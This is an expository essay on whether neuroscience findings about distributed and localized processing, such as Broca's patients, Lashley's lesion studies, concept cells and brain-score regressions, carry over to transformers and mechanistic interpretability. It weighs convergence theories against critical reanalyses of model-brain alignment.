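# Do findings about distributed and localized processing in the brain support claims about artificial neural networks?

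## What "distributed" and "localized" mean in a brain and in a transformer

Neuroscientists have argued since the nineteenth century about how the brain divides its work. They disagree about location, such as whether speech, memory, or face recognition depends on one particular part of the brain. They also disagree about whether the brain represents a thing such as a face by the activity of a single neuron or by a pattern of activity over many. Both disputes, and much of their vocabulary, have passed into the study of artificial neural networks. They come up most often in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out from a trained network's internal activity how it arrives at its outputs. Most of the networks they now study are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

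A paper may cite a finding about the prefrontal cortex of monkeys to support a claim about a chatbot. The finding may be evidence for the claim or only a hint about what to look for, and it can mislead if the two systems differ in a relevant way. To tell which, a reader has to know roughly how each system works and what researchers mean by "distributed" and "localized" in each.

### Neurons, units and the parts of a transformer

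A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at contacts called synapses. Some of these signals make it more likely to fire (excitation) and others make it less likely (inhibition). When excitation outweighs inhibition by enough, the cell sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre to the next neurons. A cell's spikes are all much alike, so their number and timing carry the information. Learning changes the strength of synapses.

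An artificial neuron, or unit, is a much simplified version of this. It multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The output is a single number, the unit's activation. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) presents a model of human memory built from such units, which excite and inhibit one another through connections that learning can modify.

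The transformer is the network design behind current language models and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the main object of study in mechanistic interpretability. It first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then keeps updating one vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position in the text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these vectors as parallel processing streams.

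The stream passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, the large model of 2020, has 96), and each layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block. If $x$ is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{Feedforward}(x').$$

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier blocks have added. Whatever one block adds stays available to all later blocks unless some component adds the negative of it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at a position into a score for every token that could come next.

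An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and each earlier one, uses them to take a weighted average of the positions' contents, and adds the result to the stream at the position being updated. A name near the start of a paragraph can therefore affect the prediction of a pronoun near the end. Each head handles only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

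The feedforward block contains the units that most resemble single neurons in a brain. Working on one position at a time, each feedforward neuron measures how far the stream points in a certain direction, applies its nonlinear function, and adds a corresponding amount of another direction to the stream. One block typically has four times as many of these neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it. This is one reason to expect superposition, in which a model uses overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

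A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations change with every input. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so "where" something happens can mean either in which component, such as a head or layer, or at which token position, and only the component has a clear counterpart in a brain.

A feedforward neuron is a real unit of the system because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream's coordinates are not real units in this sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning that the system treats no set of axes as special. It is a substantive claim that a concept occupies many feedforward neurons, or many cells in a cortex. The same claim about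 coordinates of the stream is not very informative, because a suitable rotation would put the concept on one axis.

### How units code a thing, and where a function happens

People use "distributed" in two senses. It can describe how the activity of a group of units represents something, or which parts of a system a function depends on.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions of local and distributed codes. In a local code, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed code, a pattern over many units stands for a thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Four units, A to D, and four objects are enough to show the difference. A 1 means that the unit is on.

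| Object | Local code (A B C D) | Distributed code (A B C D) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

In the local code, recording from unit B reveals whether a cat is in view. In the distributed code, the same unit is on for both dogs and cats, so it marks animals, and unit D marks vehicles. Unit A is on for dogs and trucks, which have nothing obvious in common, so an interpretability researcher would call it a polysemantic neuron. The same distributed code can thus contain some units that are easy to interpret and others that are hard.

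The codes also fail differently. If unit B stops working, a cat produces no activity in the local code, the same as when no object is present. In the distributed code, the four patterns lose a digit but remain distinct, so a downstream unit could still learn to tell the objects apart. The distributed code also affects how a network generalizes. Suppose the network learns that dogs need feeding by strengthening the connections that lead out of A and B. It will then partly apply this to cats, which share B with dogs. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and immediately thinks it more likely that gorillas do. But the network will also partly apply what it learned about feeding to trucks, which share A with dogs and don't need feeding. Harmful transfer of this kind is called interference.

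The distributed code is also ambiguous when two things appear together. A dog and a car turn on all four units, and so do a cat and a truck, so the code cannot distinguish the two scenes as the local code can. A sparse code is a compromise between the two. Each thing activates more than one unit but far fewer than half, so patterns are seldom confused. However, a sparse code has less capacity than a distributed one, because a unit that is on one time in a hundred carries only about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit for a unit that is on half the time.

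Hinton and colleagues also worked out how much a distributed code can save. Suppose that $n$ units have to record the position of a point in a space of $k$ dimensions. A local code cuts the space into small separate zones, one to a unit, and its accuracy grows only as $n^{1/k}$. In two dimensions, twice the accuracy takes four times as many units; in six dimensions, which is what it takes to specify the end of an edge in three-dimensional space, it takes 64 times as many. Now make the zones large and let them overlap, so that each point lies in many of them. As the point moves, the pattern of active units changes whenever it crosses the boundary of a zone, and the accuracy is proportional to

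$$n\,r^{\,k-1},$$

where $r$ is the radius of a zone. Broad, sloppy units give the finer code. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. The advantage lasts only as long as few things are present at once (the dog and the car again), and as a rule of thumb the zones should be no wider than the usual distance between them. Nothing in the derivation requires the units to be living cells.

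The code the four units use doesn't determine where in a network object recognition happens. Suppose all four units are in one region of a larger network, and a second region recognizes sounds. Destroying the first region would leave the network unable to recognize any object, but its hearing would be as good as before. Object recognition is therefore localized in that region, whichever column of the table describes the code. Conversely, the four units of the local code could be in four distant regions. Each unit would still stand for one object, but object recognition as a whole would be spread across the four regions, and damage to any one of them would leave the network unable to recognize one object.

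Hinton and colleagues wrote in 1986 that many people mistakenly thought distributed representations conflicted with the clinical evidence for specialized brain regions. They answered that the brain still needs separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, and that the distributed patterns occur inside these modules. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." A study that finds a concept in a pattern over thousands of a model's neurons therefore does not show whether the model uses that concept in one layer or in forty.

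### From Broca's patients to the connectionists

The evidence for localization began with speech. In April 1861, a dying man named Leborgne came under the care of Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital. For twenty-one years Leborgne had been able to say little except the syllable "tan", but he understood nearly everything people said to him and could tell the time from a watch. Broca's colleague Auburtin had publicly said he would give up the theory that speech depends on the frontal lobes if a patient who had lost speech turned out to have undamaged frontal lobes. Broca therefore had him examine Leborgne and give a diagnosis before the autopsy. The autopsy showed a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, and Broca traced the original damage to the frontal lobe.

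Broca explained more clearly than many who later cited him what evidence would show whether speech is localized. If damage to any part of the cortex could abolish speech, it was not localized. If the damage always lay in the same convolution (one of the folds of the cortex), speech was localized to that convolution. If the damage always lay in the same lobe but in varying convolutions, functions were localized to regions rather than single folds. Broca also held that a function has to be analyzed before anyone searches for its organ. He had carefully distinguished the articulation of words, which his patient Leborgne had lost, from the general ability to connect signs with ideas, which Leborgne had kept.

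A second patient, Lelong, with similar damage followed within months, and *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) concludes that modern imaging of the two preserved brains partly vindicates Broca. The exact location is less certain. *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* reports that, after strokes in the left frontal lobe, damage to the two cortical areas now called Broca's area did not contribute to lasting speech impairment. In both of Broca's patients, the damage had extended to neighbouring cortex and the fibres beneath. This evidence changes where the boundaries of the speech region should be drawn more than it counts against localization.

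The best-known evidence on the other side came from the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who cut or removed parts of rats' cortex and tested how well the rats learned and remembered mazes. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he reported that small injuries had little or no lasting effect. With larger injuries, the loss of memory grew with the amount of tissue destroyed and, within wide limits, did not depend on where the injury was. The most capable animal he had studied was one whose cortex he had divided along the whole length of each hemisphere. He concluded that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue and not of individual cells.

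These results bear on where memories are stored. Lashley also drew a conclusion from them about how memories are coded, but the evidence for that is weaker. He granted that memory loss after an injury might also mean that cells specialized for a habit exist but are scattered evenly through the cortex. Maze experiments are poorly suited to deciding between the two explanations, since a rat can find its way by sight, smell and touch, and an injury to any one area may take away only one of these. According to Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, the Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiments in 1931 and questioned whether success in a maze measures intelligence at all. Lashley's later position was milder than his reputation suggests. By 1950, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he held that memories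 are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex, which is close to how Hinton and colleagues later described modules.

Meanwhile, physiologists had learned to record from single cells, and many came to regard the neuron as the natural unit of explanation. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow set out this view as five "dogmas". One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons, which means that the code is sparse. The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a term the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined around 1969 for a neuron that responds to one's grandmother, however she appears, and to nothing else. The idea served mainly as a joke and as something for textbooks to argue against, although Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar, which he called gnostic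 neurons.

Later recordings from the human medial temporal lobe found "concept cells" that respond to, for example, Jennifer Aniston or the Sydney Opera House, which made the joke about grandmother cells look less absurd. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare these cells with the "cat neurons" that researchers have found in vision models. Neither kind is necessarily a grandmother cell in the strict sense, because a neuron that fires for only one actress in an experiment may also fire for things that weren't shown, and other neurons may fire for her too. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, treat such cells as the rare end of a continuum on which most cells respond to several things at once.

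The distributed alternative got its modern form from the connectionists, researchers of the 1980s who modelled the mind with networks of simple units. They drew on psychology, computing and geometry as well as on what was known about the brain. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, opens with the question "What makes people smarter than machines?" The chapter on distributed representations starts from people's ability to recall a thing from a partial and even partly wrong description, which a conventional computer does badly because it needs the address of whatever it retrieves. The chapter takes its evidence for brain modules from neurology. Its main argument for broad, overlapping units is the geometric one above, which Hinton and colleagues then applied to the brain. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to a feature anywhere in a large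 part of the visual field, and the usual explanation was that they help an animal recognize an object wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues suggested that the cells might instead serve to pinpoint where the feature is.

A brain theory and a network model may be similar because one borrowed from the other or because both drew on the same mathematics. Researchers still carry ideas between the two fields. Serre and Pavlick, for example, propose that neuroscientists test whether relations between concepts in the human brain follow the simple vector arithmetic that researchers have found in language models.

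### Two arguments from brains to language models

Two inferences show how such borrowing works when someone relies on it for a conclusion. The first can go by the name of the mixed-selectivity argument:

1. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity: they respond to combinations of task variables and not to one variable alone.
2. Where neurons respond in this way, it takes a pattern over many of them to represent a variable.
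3. A language model resembles the prefrontal cortex in being a large network of simple units that has learned to perform many tasks.
4. Networks that are alike in this respect code information alike.
5. Therefore a language model spreads its concepts over many neurons.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious version of this argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They cite the original study of mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex to support the remark that neural representations may not always align with individual neurons. Their version doesn't need step 4, because one example is enough to show that something is possible, and they recommend that researchers treat the choice between neurons and patterns as a hypothesis to test in each network. The full argument does need step 4, and nothing in the prefrontal recordings supports it. One could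 defend step 4 by the efficiency of broad, overlapping units, but that reasoning applies to a model directly, without any evidence from monkeys. The full argument's conclusion also has to be about feedforward neurons, since in the residual stream its truth would depend on the choice of axes. It concerns only coding and does not imply that a model's functions have no particular location.

The second can be called the two-memories argument. It starts from the theory of complementary learning systems, according to which the hippocampus learns single episodes quickly while the neocortex learns general structure slowly.

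1. The brain has a fast memory system and a slow one.
2. It has both because a single network that changed quickly enough to store each new episode would overwrite what it already knew.
3. A language model also has to combine general knowledge with new particulars.
4. Therefore a language model needs a fast system and a slow one.
5. A language model adapts to material in its prompt without any change of weights (in-context learning), and it stores what it learned from training in its weights (in-weights learning).
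6. Therefore a language model already has both systems.

Claiming that a network needs something takes different evidence from claiming that the network has it, though people often make both claims together. Step 4 depends on the reason given in step 2. That reason is partly a general fact about networks with distributed codes, in which every new item alters connections that old items also use. Hinton and colleagues discuss this fact without mentioning the hippocampus. It applies to a language model whenever someone retrains the weights on new facts, but it does not apply in the same way to a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Step 6 depends on whether in-context learning counts as a memory system, given that what the model picks up from one prompt is gone in the next conversation unless something outside the network saves it. Serre and Pavlick liken the two kinds of learning to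 human cognition, citing a study in which the interplay of in-context and in-weights learning reproduced a trade-off between flexibility and retention that psychologists have found in people. However, the human theories in that comparison are dual-process theories, which distinguish two modes of thinking and make no claim about the hippocampus and the neocortex.

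## The case that brain findings carry over to artificial networks

The mixed-selectivity argument assumed that networks that do similar things also code information in similar ways. Many researchers who compare brains with artificial networks accept some version of this assumption. They think systems that learn to solve similar problems under similar limits tend to reach similar solutions, just as different animal lineages independently evolved light-sensing cells. If they are right, a finding about a brain would be some evidence about a model, even one designed without the brain in mind.

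How much evidence it is depends on how closely the two go together. Let $M$ be the claim that a model has some property and $B$ the finding that brains have it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(M\mid B)}{P(\neg M\mid B)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}\times\frac{P(B\mid M)}{P(B\mid \neg M)}.$$

The last fraction is the probability of the brain finding if models have the property, divided by its probability if they lack it. If a researcher gives $M$ a probability of 20 percent and puts the fraction at 3, learning $B$ raises the probability of $M$ to about 43 percent. If the fraction is 1, the finding doesn't change that probability, however solid the neuroscience is. People who believe in convergence think the fraction is well above 1 for many properties, but it can still be 1 for others.

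### Why hard problems might have few solutions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of the view. Huh and colleagues count two networks as aligned if both place the same inputs close together. They argue that each task and training example limits how a network can represent its inputs, so fewer representations are suitable as tasks and examples are added. Larger networks can also reach more of the possible representations, which makes them more likely to find the best one. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data, and they treat a photograph and its caption as two projections of that reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Better language models also aligned more closely with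 vision models, although the two had learned from different kinds of data.

Huh and colleagues extend the idea to brains because brains also have to extract the structure in images, text and sounds. A skeptic might reply that brains and vision models are similar because they see the same kinds of scenes and learn to recognize the same kinds of objects. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) answers that evolution and local changes at synapses, which work with limited energy, are very different from gradient-based training with abundant computing power. If both processes reach similar solutions, those solutions don't depend on one training procedure. The skeptic's explanation would also justify carrying findings over, as long as the brain and the model share the data and the task.

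Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, build that condition into the theory. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense, understand and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, and the researchers doubt that more data and a bigger brain would give it human representations. They argue that there is no single best representation for all systems to approach. Two systems' representations align to the extent that their senses, goals, resources and experience overlap, and differ systematically where these do not. For example, most conventionally trained vision models recognize objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape. Under this weaker theory, findings can still carry over, but only after someone has checked that the relevant constraints are the same.

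Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the strongest case, with mathematical proofs, in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish two ways a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant shift converts one layer's activity into the other's, so a unit in one network may correspond to a mixture of units in the other. In strong alignment, each unit corresponds to a single unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that the task uses in the earlier layer are strongly aligned.

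For units that turn negative values into zero, the proof relies on kinks. The next layer's activity changes slope wherever such a unit switches on. A linear map can rotate and stretch this activity, but it can't erase a change of slope. The two networks can match on both sides of the nonlinearity only if their units switch on at the same places, and this pairs the units off. If a layer has $d$ units and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than $m$ of them in use, the fraction that match is at least

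$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

If a layer has 1,000 units and a task needs 600, at least 60 percent of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network.

A second theorem drops the assumption that the earlier layers already match. It applies to "minimal" networks, which roughly means networks with no redundant units in any layer. In these networks, weak alignment at the last layer forces strong alignment in the earlier layers, except in cases that have probability zero if weights are spread evenly over the possible values. Yamins and Nayebi infer that convergence between brains and artificial networks on hard tasks is probably inevitable. But they leave open whether trained networks and brains are minimal and whether training might lead networks to the exceptional cases. They speculate that evolution favored minimal brains because redundant cells waste energy. A real cortex also differs from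 the layered networks in the proofs because its cells spike and its connections run in both directions.

In transformers, they find that strong alignment can hold for feedforward neurons and attention heads but not for the coordinates of the residual stream. This is consistent with the residual stream having no privileged basis.

### Edge detectors, concept cells and multimodal neurons

Edge detectors are the clearest example of convergence. Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle in a particular place. These cells respond most strongly to patterns that resemble a Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out toward the sides. Similar filters appeared in the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was trained only to label whole photographs correctly. Bosch and colleagues note that humans, mice and various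 computational models all have such detectors, and that sparse coding theory explains them as the best way to break natural images into parts when energy is limited. Someone who knew about V1 and this explanation could have predicted AlexNet's filters. Few other comparisons between brains and networks have a shared finding, a shared cause and an explanation of why the cause produces the finding.

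Concept cells offer a more striking comparison, but the explanation for it is less certain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. If a picture excited at least one unit, the researchers then showed three to eight different views of its subject. A unit is either one cell or a few cells that the electrode can't separate. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to varied views of the same thing. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name, but not for other people dressed as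 Catwoman.

Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person and that person's name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a higher proportion in a more recent experiment, where 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) compared these cells with neurons in CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images with text. One neuron near the end of CLIP's image-processing network responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, another actress with a well-known concept cell, but they describe one for her television series, *Friends*, that fires for her. OpenAI's summary of the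 work, *Multimodal neurons*, adds that most neurons in the version of CLIP the researchers studied were easy to interpret. Many responded to emotions, animals or famous people, as cells in the human medial temporal lobe do.

The resemblance between brains and artificial networks is real but loose. Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly did not claim that one cell stands for one person. Some of their units responded to two people, and if half an hour is enough to find one picture that excites a cell, other pictures probably excite it too. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, concept cells work in assemblies, and a picture or a name that excites part of an assembly activates the rest. Researchers are still working out what the cells respond to. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and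 colleagues (2025) report that single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus encode faces by their visual features. The classical view was that such cells encode only the person's identity, regardless of visual features.

CLIP doesn't have a separate neuron for every concept either. It can often recognize San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and suspected that the information is encoded as a direction in the activations of many neurons. The abstract neurons can also cause errors with no obvious human counterpart. CLIP's "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

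Researchers also noticed this parallel after the fact. When they can search thousands of artificial neurons for one that resembles a famous cell, a match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that systems which learn to connect pictures with words can develop units that respond to the same subject in both forms. It does not show that these units do the same job in the brain and in CLIP. The cells in the temporal lobe probably serve memory for facts and events, but CLIP keeps no memory of the images it has seen.

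### How researchers score a model against a brain

For language models, the main evidence of convergence is that their activations predict brain recordings. Researchers usually test this with regression. In one widely used dataset, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each, and a scanner measured activity across the brain after every sentence. A researcher gives the same sentences to a model such as GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and adds up the token vectors in each sentence to get 1,600 numbers. For each voxel (a small block of brain tissue), the researcher then fits weights that predict the scanner's measurement for each sentence from these numbers. With only 384 sentences, the regression could easily fit noise, so it penalizes large weights.

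The test uses sentences that played no part in the fitting. If $\mathrm{MSE}_M$ is the average squared error of the model's predictions and $\mathrm{MSE}_I$ is the error from always guessing the average of the training data, the brain score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_M}{\mathrm{MSE}_I}.$$

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means they are perfect. Many studies instead use the correlation between predicted and actual activity, often divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings.

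The other common method, representational similarity analysis, doesn't fit any weights. For each pair of stimuli $i$ and $j$, the researcher measures how similar the model's two responses are, and does the same for the brain. The score is the correlation between the two tables of similarities:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(S^{\text{model}}_{ij},\,S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\right).$$

Regression and similarity comparisons can give different results. Copying one of a model's units a hundred times gives a regression no new information, but it changes the similarity table because the copied unit dominates every comparison. Neither method shows whether single units in the model match single cells, and each voxel also pools the activity of many cells.

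In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the data. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be learning to predict the next word. Even untrained transformers, with random weights, scored surprisingly well, and some researchers inferred that the architecture itself was brain-like.

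*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains and models represent the same underlying reality, models should match brains better when they are larger, train on more tasks or handle images as well as text. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) offers some support for the general pattern, reporting that better-performing models align more closely with brain activity in both language and vision. But Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, found that although training improved language models' match to brain data, how well a model predicted text was a poor guide to how well it matched.

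### What remains of the scores after better controls

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the three datasets from the 2021 study. Earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage ended up in both. Scans taken close together in time look alike whatever the person is reading. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language, only which passage a scan came from and how close it was to the passage's other scans. With shuffled data, these features scored higher than GPT2-XL and accounted for 82 percent of the variation GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 percent in the other. Keeping each passage within a single set largely reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, moving the middle layers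 from worst to best.

When whole passages were held out for testing, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98 and 100 percent of the variation in brain responses that an untrained GPT2-XL explained. An untrained network can carry this information by accident. Its nonlinear function gives each token's vector a slightly positive average, so the sum over a sentence grows with the number of tokens. An untrained model's high score at predicting brain responses is therefore poor evidence that transformers are brain-like.

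For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added simple features one group at a time. The percentages are the share of the variation explained by GPT2-XL that these features also explain.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + a fixed vector for each content word | 81% | 90% |
| + vectors for word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

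The first two rows involve almost none of the processing of words in context that transformers are known for. On the second dataset, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82 percent of what the trained model explained. On the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter tests to other recordings. A model's features had to predict brain activity better than the best of several controls, such as random features of the same size and the model's own features shifted in time. They also had to reproduce patterns that different brain recordings share, lose the expected predictions when a candidate mechanism was missing, and come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. Without the stricter controls, 196 of 414 comparisons would have counted as successes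 because they beat a simple baseline.

A test that nothing passes may be too hard, so Jia also checked whether this one could detect known signals. An artificial signal passed all four parts. Brain recordings used in place of the model passed the shared-patterns part on all nine measures in one dataset but on none in another. Language models also failed that part in the second dataset, but this is weak evidence against them because the brain recordings failed too. Jia limits the conclusion to the recordings and model features in the study and doesn't claim that no language model could align with a brain.

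Defenders of convergence have good replies to part of this criticism. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a linear match between two sets of highly nonlinear responses is very unlikely to occur by chance, and that a large number of model features can't explain why successive layers match successive brain areas in the right order. This reply is strongest for vision. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models which generalize well also resemble one another and the human visual cortex more closely. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports that the brain areas a vision model matches last during training are those that mature late in people. Sentence length can't explain either result. For language, though, Yamins and Nayebi cite the 2021 study as a possible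 exception to the orderly match between layers and areas.

Even the critical results partly support the case for carrying findings over. Adding fixed word vectors to sentence length and position greatly improved predictions of brain responses, so the brain's responses and the model's do share information about which words a sentence contains and probably about what they mean. Feghhi and colleagues also warn that their datasets are small, and that complex features might show a larger advantage with more recordings from each person. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, take a middle position that fits this evidence. They argue that successful prediction suggests a model captures dimensions relevant to human language, but that claims about mechanism need other evidence, including causal evidence. Serre and Pavlick illustrate the difference between prediction and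 mechanism with models trained on simulated orbits. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws.

Comparisons between artificial networks have similar problems. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making networks deeper or wider raises their similarity scores even without real convergence. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall geometry disappeared, but networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that networks also match in how they relate inputs beyond near neighbors, but it too finds weaker convergence with measures that require closer numerical agreement. So networks seem to match more in which inputs they represent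 as similar than in the exact distances between them.

### Two lessons from neuroscience for interpretability

*Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, cites two approaches to explaining thought that the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished in 2021. One explains thought by the connections between particular neurons and the computations each performs. The other, the population-level view, explains it by patterns of activity across many neurons and how those patterns change. Zou and colleagues favor the second approach for language models. They compare a model's activity under contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and look for a direction in activation space that separates the two. They then add or subtract that direction and see whether the model's behavior changes.

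The brain evidence adds little to this argument. The method is useful only if changing the direction makes a model more honest, and that doesn't depend on whether the population-level view of the brain is right. Neuroscience helped researchers decide where to look, but the evidence came from experiments on models. Convergence also doesn't clearly favor studying whole populations over single neurons. If the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi applied to a model and a brain, individual feedforward neurons in the model would have individual counterparts in the brain, which would be a reason to study them.

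Dan Hendrycks, one of Zou's co-authors, reached the discouraging conclusion with Laura Hiscott in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that complex systems, including brains, can rarely be explained from their smallest parts up, and that attempts to explain AI models neuron by neuron will therefore disappoint. The two conclusions are compatible, since researchers who doubt bottom-up explanation have a reason to start with whole representations. But the discouraging one relies more heavily on neuroscience, because it uses that field's slow progress to predict slow progress in AI interpretability.

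The forecast depends on why neuroscience has progressed slowly. If brains are too complex to explain from their parts, language models may be too, but if the main obstacle is that brains are hard to observe and manipulate, the forecast fails. In a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had already given reasons to favor the second explanation. Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons, for a limited time and with noise, while researchers studying an artificial network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs. Even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong they are, whereas all of a network's weights are available. Researchers can also easily silence any artificial neuron, set it to any value or edit a single connection. One group rewrote a large part of a network by hand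 and spliced it back into the model.

Olah also points out that artificial networks can have fewer distinct neurons than their size suggests, because vision networks often reuse the same weights at every place in an image. By his count, early vision in the image classifier InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in human V1. To find out what makes an artificial neuron fire, a researcher can start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. Researchers at different institutions can also build on one another's work on the same neuron, because they can all study identical copies of the network. This is impossible with an animal's neuron once the animal has died.

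These advantages answer the argument from slow progress as it stands, but some of them are smaller for language models. A transformer reuses its weights at every token position, yet GPT-3 still has about 4.7 million distinct feedforward neurons, far too many to study one at a time by hand. Text is also harder to adjust gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Even full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) mentions a failed attempt by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording in 2017 to understand a microprocessor as a neuroscientist would. Hendrycks and Hiscott may therefore be right about bottom-up interpretability, but the evidence has to come from trying it on models.

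In a 2026 keynote to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference, Olah reasoned in the other direction, from models to brains. He argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains. According to the same account, by a neuroscientist in the audience, the talk was not well received. The writer accepted the argument but thought it overlooked that most people attend such a conference because they are interested in animals and brains rather than in intelligent systems generally.

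### Whether the right property converges

The evidence for convergence is good for early visual filters, fairly good for the order of processing in vision, and weaker for how language models process words in context. The mixed-selectivity argument depends on a different similarity, that single units in a language model respond to combinations of variables like cells in the prefrontal cortex do. Brain scores can't show this, because they use regression, which can predict the activity of a cell or voxel from any mixture of units. Two systems could match perfectly by that measure even if one had a separate unit for each variable and the other mixed the variables within each unit.

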